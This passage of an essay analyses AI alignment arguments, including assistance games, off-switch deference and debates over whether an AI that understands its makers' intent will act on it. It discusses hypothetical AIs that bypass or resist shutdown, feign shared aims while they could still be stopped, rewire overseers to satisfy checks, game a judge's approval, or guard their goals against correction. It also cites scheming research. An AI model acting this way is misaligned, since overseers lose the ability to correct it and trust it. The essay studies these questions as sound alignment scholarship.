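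A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and only 10(1 − ε) by deferring, so any chance that she makes a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Bypassing a person isn't always bad; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot's deference then depends on its uncertainty and on how well it thinks the person decides. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person in charge has limited reasoning, a robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

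### How well the games work

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because an exact solution requires planning over everything the assistant might come to believe. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero does better by learning to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then planning with those predictions.

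The AssistanceZero assistant built about a quarter of the house when working with a simulated human. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. It also responded to corrections, so when it had built the walls too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. An agent that aims at whatever the player wants should behave this way, although houses are much easier to describe than most human purposes.

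*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guaranteed performance when a human and an assistant play an assistance game repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

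*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the games to language models. Its assistant lists several things the user might have meant, estimates how much a clarifying question would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The users were simulated, and the assistant relied on a language model's estimates of how well each action would suit each possible intent.

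A robot can also aim at what a person wants and be a poor judge of it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. If she wants shape A, her only good move is to put the next block at the side. If she wants B, she can put it at the side or on top. The robot may assume that she picks at random among her good moves, without thinking about how it will interpret them. If she then puts the block at the side, the robot raises its probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* was 0.3, this gives only 0.46, so the robot completes B. It also completes B if she puts the block on top. Whenever *b* is below one third, she therefore cannot stop it from building B, even if she wants A.

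The robot would do better to assume that she chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side means A. This assumption could start another series of interpretations, in which she anticipates how the robot will read her move, the robot anticipates that, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for one class of games the reasoning can stop once the robot has accounted for her anticipating a simpler robot. The series is harmless because it starts from a person who simply does the task, and each level depends only on the one below.

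### When the robot's theory of people is wrong

A more serious problem arises if the robot's starting assumptions rule out the truth. In an example from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI considers three accounts of what is valuable and starts to act on one of them. Its programmers reach for the off switch, which convinces the AI that this account is wrong and leaves two that are equally likely. Suppose that a compromise between those two would score 0.5 and that letting the programmers take over would score 0.8. The AI then prefers to be switched off, unless it can avoid the switch, study people until it knows which account is right, and act on that one for a score of 1.

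This may turn out well if one of the remaining accounts is true. Otherwise, the AI ends up confident in a false account and has no reason to accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a reply from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games. He says that the AI could become certain of a false account only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero, and that an AI with a very slightly wrong account would probably still serve people better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that any rule anyone can now write down for learning human values would end up far from those values.

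This disagreement affects what "whatever they want" can mean in practice. The designers have to supply a rule for inferring what people want from evidence about them, and the AI will pursue whatever the rule delivers. If the rule is bad enough, an AI with the flexible aim will be as stubborn as the robot that keeps bringing coffee. The post's objection is that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone must now get the rule right. One correct rule would be enough, however, so this does not start another regress. Russell compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. The comparison shows that moving up a level can be progress, but it is limited because mathematicians already know what a square root is.

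*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is always a right answer for the rule to find. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and represents uncertainty only about which one it is. If some of her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no single function ranks all her options.

### Whose intent, at what time, and how to install the aim

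Suppose the manager did mean for the agent to delete the backups, because they contain evidence of a fraud. An agent that aims to do what she intends will delete them. Gabriel notes that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and considers other things an AI could aim at, including people's informed preferences, their interests and moral values. Each raises the question of who gets to choose, which he thinks calls for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. The customers whose data is in the backups would presumably want a say. Even an agent perfectly disposed to do what the manager meant would not settle this question, which is about justification.

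Her intent may also change, or not exist yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) notes that people often begin a task without fully formed goals, and trains models to help them work out what they want. The manager may never have thought about backups until the agent asks, and her answer may depend on how it words the question. If the agent aims at what she will want later, it could succeed by persuading her to want something easy to achieve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round but assume the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant influenced them.

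Even if the designers knew exactly whose intent they wanted an AI to follow, and when, they would still have to give it that aim. In their 2016 paper on assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that AI misalignment arises entirely from missing information, because people who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is true of the robot in their model, whose objective is a line in a definition, but nobody writes down the objective of a trained language model. Yudkowsky says that we don't know how to tell such a system even to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. Russell replies that this problem is particular to deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. The assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is a modest example, because a program around the language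 model compares asking with acting.

Training can also install a slightly different aim. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and warn that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building. Their main method scores the pair's work against the blueprint, which the training program has but the assistant can't see. For language models, they suggest having a second model judge whether the assistant has completed a task, using a description hidden from the assistant. They expect this to give the assistant less reason to deceive users than training on human approval does. But an assistant that aimed at the judge's approval would earn the same scores as one that aimed at what the user meant, except where the judge made a mistake.

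## Arguments for AI risk that move from inference to motivation

By definition, the robot in an assistance game aims at what its human wants. Several well-known arguments for AI risk are about systems that understand people very well but may not have that aim. One starts from Carroll's dialogue, and the others are easy to mistake for that one.

### The word "fuzzle"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells the dialogue in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He thinks the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic" for modus ponens, roughly a disposition to use it. A rock lacks this too, so it would never reach a conclusion however many premises someone gave it.

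Yudkowsky then moves from inference to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". He imagines a mind that can use modus ponens and believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling them off is fuzzle. It also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It can conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing about this unless it also has a dynamic that sends fuzzle actions to the system that controls its movements. Adding the belief that sending fuzzle actions to that system is itself fuzzle doesn't help. Even a proof that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it would have no effect unless the mind already tended to replace its own code with whatever code it believed to be more fuzzle.

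The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Adding beliefs to a mind that has no disposition to use modus ponens will not make it draw conclusions.
2. Adding beliefs to a mind that has no disposition to act on what it believes to be fuzzle, or to rewrite itself accordingly, will not make it do fuzzle things.
3. So no argument will move every possible mind to do what is fuzzle.

A reader could easily go on to a further line, which is not in the post:

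4. So an advanced AI that knows what is right, or what its designers meant, will not act on it.

Lines 1 to 3 don't confuse justification with motivation, because they are about causes. Yudkowsky reads Carroll much as Ryle does, as showing what a mind must be able to do, not what entitles it to a conclusion. Justification comes in only with the proof that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle. Yudkowsky keeps it separate from motivation there, since the proof could be sound and still leave the mind unchanged. One commenter objects that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you are starting in the right place. This is a fair point about justification, and the post has no answer to it, but the claim about what moves a mind to act doesn't depend on an answer.

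Another commenter, Ari, thought that the Tortoise could restart the regress. It could accept that a dynamic sends fuzzle actions to the motor system, then ask for Dynamic 2, which says to run the first one, and then for Dynamic 3, which says to run Dynamic 2. The reply in the comments was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things". Ari had treated the dynamic as another instruction, perhaps because Yudkowsky had to describe it in words. Yudkowsky later added a note that the description is not itself a dynamic, since a piece of paper just lies there, and that he would have had to write a Java applet, a small computer program, to supply a real one. Strictly, even the applet would do nothing until a computer ran it. The regress ends at the machinery, which follows the laws of physics without needing an instruction to do so.

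Yudkowsky says that no program is so persuasive that you can run it on a rock, and a commenter asks whether a silicon chip isn't technically a rock. The joke illustrates the error in line 4. Engineers made silicon compute by rearranging it, not by arguing with it. Developers likewise change an untrained network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which can give it dispositions it did not have before. Another commenter adds that telling a mind something is not always clearly distinct from setting it in motion, because a weak signal can give a programmable mind a new way of working.

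The commenters also disagree about what "fuzzle" means. One suggests "morally right". Another replies that, as Yudkowsky describes it, the word just means "chosen", since everything a system decides to do goes to its action system. If so, a mind without the dynamic never does anything. This puts it in the same position as Dreier's Ann, who lacks the means/ends rule, and makes the parallel with modus ponens very close.

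If "fuzzle" means "morally right" or "what my designers meant", however, a mind with no disposition to do what is fuzzle may still be very active. Like the agent that took the kernel shortcut, it might do whatever it expects to score well. It might believe that pulling the toddler off the tracks is fuzzle and still go on with its work. Because such a mind infers and acts as well as any other, we could tell from its abilities that it uses something like modus ponens, but not whether it is disposed to do what is fuzzle.

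Yudkowsky's parallel is sound, but line 4 overextends it. The best repair is to make line 4 conditional: if training does not give an AI a disposition to do what its designers meant, telling it what they meant will not make up for this. A prediction also requires the independent premise that training will fail to give AI systems this disposition, or will make it too weak to outweigh others. The way children learn about right and wrong suggests how training might succeed. They act before they have any idea of either, and then learn to call some of the things they already do "right". When someone later tells them that something else is right, they may do that too.

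### Code for "do what I mean"

The next argument comes from a long dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard over whether an AI could learn to value human happiness from examples. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes much of it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network that has learned to recognise smiling human faces. He argued that a powerful enough AI of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network would count these as smiles too. Hibbard replied that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

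In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky answered that even competent programmers tend at this point to imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He had already argued in *Ghosts in the Machine* that nothing happens in an AI, however obvious or sensible it seems to us, unless the programmers' instructions lead to it through some chain of causes. The programmers don't have to foresee everything, though. Deep Blue, a chess computer, made better moves than its makers could have programmed explicitly, but it found them by running the code they wrote.

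Programmers could add a second piece of code that compares the AI's goals with what they intended. According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky calls this an extremely good idea but warns that it can also go wrong. If the code maximises the programmers' satisfaction with the AI's goals, the best way to do that might be to rewire the programmers' brains. The programmers could try to write code that embodies "do what I mean", but "it is possible to mess up that code as well".

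His argument is short:

1. Anything inside an AI that corrects its goals is part of its code or a product of that code.
2. People can make mistakes in any code they write.
3. So they can make mistakes in the code for doing what they mean.

Checking code that happens to be correct works without a second piece of code to check it, just as the first step of an argument can be valid before anyone has examined it. Yudkowsky's point therefore doesn't lead to a regress in which each piece of checking code needs another, though it can sound that way. He says only that a mistake is possible, so there may be none.

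Further checks help only against errors that the checkers don't share. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal code is wrong with probability 0.2 and that a checker misses one error in ten. The probability of an uncorrected error is then 0.02, and a second checker that makes its mistakes independently reduces it to 0.002. But suppose that the programmers misunderstand their own wishes with probability 0.05, and that whenever they do, the same misunderstanding gets into the goal code and every checker. The probability of an uncorrected error then cannot fall below 0.05, however many checkers they write. Yudkowsky's examples are of this second kind, with goal code that uses smiles as a substitute for happiness and checking code that uses the programmers' satisfaction as a substitute for what they want.

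Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. The answer depends on how the AI's decision rule uses the check. If the AI maximises the probability that the programmers will be satisfied, and an honest plan would satisfy them with probability 0.7 and rewiring with probability 0.99, it will choose rewiring. If the AI must instead get their agreement before carrying out any plan, and rewiring them counts as a plan, it has to ask them before doing it.

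This argument doesn't involve justification, so it never moves from justification to motivation. But the fact that people can botch this code doesn't show that they will. The argument needs an independent premise that developers who try to make an AI do what they mean will usually get something else and will not notice in time. Yudkowsky gives a better reason for this premise than the general fallibility of code. He points out that even a million labelled pictures may not include a microscopic smiley face, so they do not determine how the network will classify one. His point is about how trained networks generalise, and it applies to systems whose goals nobody wrote down as code.

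### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

In a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, the narrator wishes for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to fulfil his values, and he ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger rules out that the AI was too stupid to understand him, too weak to help, or built to hate him. The remaining possibility, which gave the dispute its slogan, is that the AI understood what he meant and didn't care.

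Bensinger criticizes a plan for making AI safe by getting it to follow the real meaning of instructions. The builders would then tell the AI to "satisfy my preferences" and wait for it to become intelligent enough to work out what these were. He raises seven quite different objections.

Point 1 is about interpretation. Builders cannot get a simple AI started by telling it to understand the true meaning of their sentences, because it may not yet understand that instruction. This is the application regress, and it stops if the builders can use something other than instructions to give the AI some ability to interpret language. Points 2 to 5 are about how hard this would be and do not involve a regress. For example, meaning might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, or an AI might need to understand human preferences before it could understand human speech.

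Bensinger turns to motivation in point 6, which is about the word "do" in "do what you're told". An AI that understood its instructions might still attach the wrong value to what the speaker took for granted. Even here, Bensinger does not completely separate understanding from motivation, since he says the AI might misunderstand or misvalue these assumptions.

Point 7 is about the order of events, and he considers it a special source of confusion. Nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to build it with in the first place. He develops this into his main argument:

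1. A superintelligence will get its values from an earlier and simpler system, the seed, which people build.
2. The builders have to give the seed its values before there is a superintelligence to advise them.
3. Without such advice, they will not know how to specify the right values.
4. A seed with the wrong values will not adopt the right ones just because it later discovers what its builders meant.
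5. So the superintelligence will know what its builders meant and will have the wrong values.

The builders need advice from a trustworthy superintelligence to design the seed, but they need a well-designed seed to get such a superintelligence. This circle is vicious for the same reason that Anne gets no sugar if everyone in the chain has to borrow it first. It has little to do with Carroll's regress, because even a machine that would make every inference and take every step its makers wanted could not advise them before they had built it.

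Line 4 is the only line about motivation. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would change its values because it would recognise them as a mistake moves from a justification for changing them to a prediction that it will. Bensinger rejects this step. He considers telling a seed AI to give up its original values once it understands what friendliness to humans is. But the builders would have to program this instruction too, using their own criteria for friendliness, and a small error in those criteria would send the AI towards the wrong values. This is the same as Yudkowsky's point about botched code.

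Line 2 is probably the weakest, because it leaves out everything between the seed and the superintelligence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post about how well these arguments have held up, Bensinger says that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 as early as it did. The post suggests that people at MIRI expected this ability to arrive too late to help with safety. Since it arrived early, builders can ask a moderately capable system for advice before they build a stronger one, and check at least some of that advice. They still have to trust the weaker system to some extent, so the question of motivation comes up again, but they can test that system before much depends on it.

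Line 3 also needs the support of an independent premise about training, which Bensinger supplies. He says that it is easy to reward a machine for becoming more intelligent, because its performance can be tested against reality, but hard to reward it for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas. He adds that intelligence can improve gradually from a clumsy start, whereas a system with half the right values is as likely to get worse as better when it modifies itself. If training worked as well for values as for intelligence, the builders might get the seed right without understanding how.

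### A dispute about the title

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some people argued that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic, because the model was quite good at following directions as people intended them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* gives what it admits is a caricature of MIRI's answer. In this version, the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" means that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

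The post argues that this misreads Bensinger. His genie maximises exactly the function its programmers gave it and doesn't care about the intention behind that function. It does not work out what a speaker wants and then disobey. On this reading, builders have two separate problems besides getting an AI to understand people. They need a usable statement of what people value, which MIRI called the value identification problem, and they need an AI that acts on that statement. The post's evidence that MIRI also considered the value identification problem hard includes a talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, about the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia*. The broom floods the room because Mickey's objective, to fill a cauldron, left out other things he cared about.

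GPT-4 can say which outcomes are good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, and the post considers this close to an adequate solution to the value identification problem. An AI that only understood people's values would not be enough, because it might lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 states its judgements where people can check them. The post does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

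Bensinger's text fits the post's reading better, since he traces the disaster to what the programmers wrote in the seed. But that reading makes the title rather misleading, and it applies most directly to systems with an explicit, programmed objective. A language model could instead go wrong in the way the other reading describes, by pursuing neither what people said nor what they meant. GPT-4's good judgements about outcomes are strong evidence that value identification is easier than MIRI expected, but much weaker evidence about what motivates GPT-4. Its habit of carrying out what users intend is more relevant to its motivation, at least in ordinary use.

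### An AI that knows its makers meant something else

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the simplest version of the argument. Suppose an AI has the final goal of making people happy, and finds that it can do this most effectively by putting electrodes in their brains. The AI may well understand that its makers did not mean this. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its makers meant, so it has only an instrumental interest in what they meant. For example, it might use this knowledge to pretend to share their aims while they could still stop it.

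1. The AI acts to achieve its final goal, G.
2. What its makers meant, D, is different from G.
3. Learning that they meant D does not change its final goal.
4. So it will act on D only where doing so helps it to achieve G.

This argument is valid and contains no regress. MIRI's research agenda, which *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes, cites the book for a similar conclusion and supports it with a comparison to evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. The comparison supports line 3 because these people understand the process that made them and still want what they wanted before.

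Bostrom's earlier paper gives another reason for line 3. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it usually has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom lists exceptions, including an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, and one that has a final goal about what its own goals should be. An AI whose final goal is to want whatever its makers meant it to want would be an exception of the second kind.

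In the same paper, Bostrom also keeps questions of justification out of the argument. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no view on that and says only that the man might still be excellent at prediction and planning. Similarly, Bostrom can leave open whether an AI ought to do what its makers meant, because line 4 depends only on which goal the AI has.

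The risk therefore comes entirely from line 2. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that line 2 could be true of a very intelligent AI. In the same paper, Bostrom says that an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal down, since counting sand grains takes far fewer words to describe. If they train a network on human writing instead, the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to what they will get. Bostrom's argument needs the premise that training will leave AI systems with goals that differ in important ways from what their makers meant.

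### Grown and crafted AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this premise in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, concedes that people who understood intelligence well enough and could craft it carefully should eventually be able to build an AI that understands what "do what we mean" involves and is motivated to do exactly that. They would not have to list every human desire and give each one a weight. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot be relying on Carroll's regress, or any other regress, to show that such an AI is impossible.

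Their objection is to current methods, which they describe as growing an AI rather than crafting one. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is motivated to do what people mean is possible.
2. Current training rewards behaviour, and many different motives would produce the behaviour it rewards.
3. Most of these motives would lead the AI away from what people mean once it had far more power and many more options.
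4. So current training will probably not produce an AI that is motivated to do what people mean.

They warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. An AI that gave only 1 per cent weight to what people really want might still leave them something once it had satisfied its other wants. But an AI that wanted something else that happened to coincide with helping people during training might leave them nothing.

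Even a goal that sounds right may have the wrong content. The supplement considers an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematode worms are people and build a paradise for them. The AI could do either while understanding what people mean by the phrase, because it might care only about its own version.

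Yudkowsky and Soares think that, in practice, the more important part of the problem is making an AI that lets people correct their mistakes, even when a correction would greatly change what the AI does. Bostrom's point about preserving goals helps explain why this might be difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's willingness to be corrected to become harder to maintain as AI becomes more capable, and they think competition between developers would make the problem worse.

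This argument does not replace one regress with another, and its premise about training is explicit. Its weak point is the step from line 3 to line 4. Suppose that 1,000 motives would produce the behaviour that training rewards, and that only one of them is to do what people mean. The probability of getting that motive is 0.1 per cent if training is equally likely to produce each one, but 50 per cent if training is 999 times as likely to produce it as any particular other. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that training does not strongly favour the good motives.

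### Human concepts as material for motives

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason to think that training may favour motives involving concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of human writing, which requires some grasp of these concepts. The model therefore already has them when developers later train it to be a helpful assistant, which makes the motives shaped by that training more likely to involve them.

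In Bensinger's argument, the builders have to give the seed AI its values before it can understand what they mean. Language models reverse this order, because they understand a good deal of what people mean before developers do most of the work on their motives. Carlsmith's point also weakens the comparison with natural selection. Evolution could not have made people want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, because until recently nobody had the concept.

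Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to develop good motives if it already has good concepts. He mentions the genie slogan and agrees that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. His argument relies on the premise that training tends to build motives out of concepts a model already has. This premise is plausible, but it also applies to other concepts. Human writing is full of cheating, flattery and getting good marks too, and training could build motives from these just as easily if they earned high scores. How much having a good concept early raises the chances of a good motive therefore depends on what developers reward.

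Carlsmith also cites evidence from existing models. Researchers who look inside them often find features that people can recognise, though he notes that researchers may mostly report the features they can understand. Fairly basic training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. In a talk on the essay, he complains that some people treat a failure like "Sydney", the strangely behaved persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the absence of more such failures as evidence that it is easier. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to learn from the failures. Someone worried about far more powerful systems could reply that neither the failures nor the successes are much evidence about those systems.

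Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that current models have strange motives. He cites research on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which one model's reasoning repeats odd phrases about illusions and watchers while it considers whether to deceive people. But he denies that strange motives alone would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind an AI that optimises the whole future for its own values, so a small error in those values could ruin everything. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for AI that follows instructions safely and rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever it might gain by them. He compares such an AI to image classifiers, which misread doctored pictures in ways no person would but are still reliable enough for many uses.

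The comparison fits ordinary situations better than it fits an AI that is looking for ways around its own restrictions. Carlsmith recognises that if an AI has a long-term goal and rejects one way of seizing power to achieve it, it may find a similar way that it does not reject. Developers would then have to make it reject enough of the alternatives, and he thinks it is unclear how hard that would be.

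## Arguments against AI risk that move from understanding to motivation

Many critics of arguments for AI risk say that a machine able to outwit humanity would surely understand what its makers wanted, and so would not do something they would find monstrous. Whether this follows depends on how the machine's understanding affects its choices. Some critics take a position on that, while others don't address it.

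### A machine that can tell a smiley face from a person

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself with the story of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard's reasoning seems to be:

1. An AI that could control the galaxy would be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent AI could tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.
3. So it would not count smiley faces as happy people.
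4. So it would not fill the galaxy with them.

Line 2 is hard to deny. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's prediction that machines of that era will read human expressions more accurately than people do. The problem is the step to line 3. A program can tell two pictures apart just by comparing them, but sorting them as its programmers would requires information that isn't in the pictures.

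In an exchange that Hibbard reproduced in an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky described programmers who train an AI on 15 items, with three human smiles as positive examples and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. After becoming superintelligent, the AI encounters 18 new items, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" classify all 15 training items the same way, but only the second rule includes the tiny smiley faces. Greater intelligence would help the AI apply either rule, but it would not make the AI use the one its programmers intended.

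In an earlier email, Yudkowsky explained why the programmers might not correct the AI in time. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody penalises it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, they will vastly outnumber its programmers' frowns.

Hibbard had a better reply than the charge of contradiction. He said that people largely agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. This condition supplies the motive that the original argument lacked, and fits his view that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them.

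By this time Hibbard had given up his 2001 proposal to hard-wire the recognition of happiness, and now preferred two learning processes. The first would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward would be the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first detected. Yudkowsky thought this had the same problem, because the AI might build molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count the chirps as agreement.

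The AI's ability to tell a loudspeaker from a person would not help Hibbard's argument, since it could also tell a smiley face from a person. He needs the premise that rewarding an AI for agreement will make it aim at the agreement of actual people. This could be true of some training methods, but it does not follow from the AI's intelligence.

### Pinker on interpretation

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar complaint in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains and still cause havoc through basic misunderstandings. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add.

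Pinker describes the ability to interpret what people intend. A robot that shot out a lamp when told to "kill the light" would lack this ability, and he is right that it would not be very intelligent. But Bostrom's AI, which puts electrodes in people's brains, has not misunderstood anyone. Like a con artist, it can understand what people intend without being motivated to do it.

Pinker also says that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. An AI that did this would avoid King Midas's mistake, but only if people's goals were among those it was trying to satisfy. Pinker can hardly say that intelligence guarantees it would have those goals, because he argues in the same book that being smart is different from wanting something. He uses that distinction to deny that an intelligent machine would want power, but it counts equally against the assumption that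 such a machine would want to comply.

His stronger argument is that engineers would not hand control of the world to a system without testing it. This claim is about what people will build and how carefully they will check it, and it does not assume that intelligence produces obedience.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore imagines a conversation with an AI that has decided to maximise human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers tell it that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. Loosemore argues that the AI has to answer "I don't care" for the story to continue.

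He thinks that this answer depends on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An AI with this doctrine can reach uncertain conclusions, but once it has reached one, it never considers that its reasoning may have led it astray. Loosemore finds this incredible in a superintelligence. Such an AI would know that its abstract terms have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. His argument is roughly this:

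1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. Its programmers' objection would be strong evidence that the plan was a mistake.
3. If it carried out the plan anyway, it would be treating its reasoning as infallible.
4. It could not coherently do that while knowing that its reasoning can go wrong.
5. So a superintelligence would not carry out the plan.

The word "mistake" changes meaning during the argument. A plan can be a mistake about what the programmers wanted, or a mistake about what will achieve the AI's goal. Suppose the goal is a certain level of dopamine. The drip would score 100 if it worked and 0 if it failed, and the best alternative would score 60. The AI is 90 per cent confident the drip will work, so the drip's expected score is 90. The programmers' objection makes the AI check its reasoning, and its confidence falls to 80 per cent. It also becomes 99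 per cent sure that the programmers never wanted the drip. The drip's expected score is now 80, which is still higher than 60, and what the programmers wanted does not affect the score. The AI therefore goes ahead with the drip, even though it has taken the objection seriously and admitted that it may be wrong.

The objection could matter more if the goal were happiness in the ordinary sense and the AI had to work out what that was. If the objection left the AI only 50 per cent confident that people on a drip would be happy in this sense, the drip's expected score would fall to 50 and the AI would choose the alternative. Loosemore's point about unclear terms applies well to this AI, because its choice depends on what it believes people mean by happiness.

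A commenter called Furcas told Loosemore that Yudkowsky and his colleagues do not believe in the doctrine. Loosemore replied in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that he had invented the phrase to summarise what they explicitly say. Steve Omohundro had argued that most advanced AIs would seek resources and resist being turned off. According to Loosemore, Omohundro readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs he was describing.

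This reply makes the doctrine easier to attribute to the AI but less damaging. A belief in its own infallibility would contradict what the AI knows, but the AI in the story does not need to hold that belief. If the doctrine is only a name for the AI's refusal to change course, the AI fits the description without contradicting itself, because someone can know that her reasoning is fallible and still stick to a plan that other people dislike.

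Loosemore goes on to predict that an AI with this flaw would notice it and redesign itself to make the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions as secure as possible. Here he does treat recognising a defect as a motive for removing it. An AI that wanted to raise dopamine levels would have reason to repair faults that made it miscalculate doses, but it would have no such reason to install secure checking code, which would stop the drips. The 2014 paper says that the AI would make itself safe. A later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says more cautiously that it would become "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

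### Logical and swarm-relaxation designs

Loosemore also argues, independently of this, that the frightening scenarios assume a particular architecture, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI. Such an AI stores its knowledge and goals as propositions, built from symbols that each stand for something definite in the world. It breaks its goals into smaller ones and seeks the highest expected utility.

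He contrasts this with swarm relaxation, in which many small elements, most of which may have no clear meaning by themselves, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as far as possible. Loosemore expects such a system's motivation to work in the same way, so no single badly worded goal could ruin everything. He says that no logical AI has anything like human ability, and he counts the roughly seven billion people in the world as swarm-relaxation intelligences.

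Suppose the aim of making people happy supports the dopamine plan with a strength of 5. A logical AI with only this aim carries out the plan. In a swarm system, people's protests might count against the plan with a strength of 3, their wish to get on with their lives with a strength of 3, and the ordinary meaning of "happy" with a strength of 2. The total is −3, so the system rejects the plan.

Loosemore's argument gives a mechanism that connects understanding to motivation, rather than inferring one from the other. The same network of constraints determines both what the system understands and what it pursues, so what it learns about people changes what it pursues. AI has also developed in the direction that Loosemore favoured. He says that swarm relaxation has more in common with neural networks than with logical AI, and the leading systems are now neural networks whose goals nobody wrote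 down as propositions.

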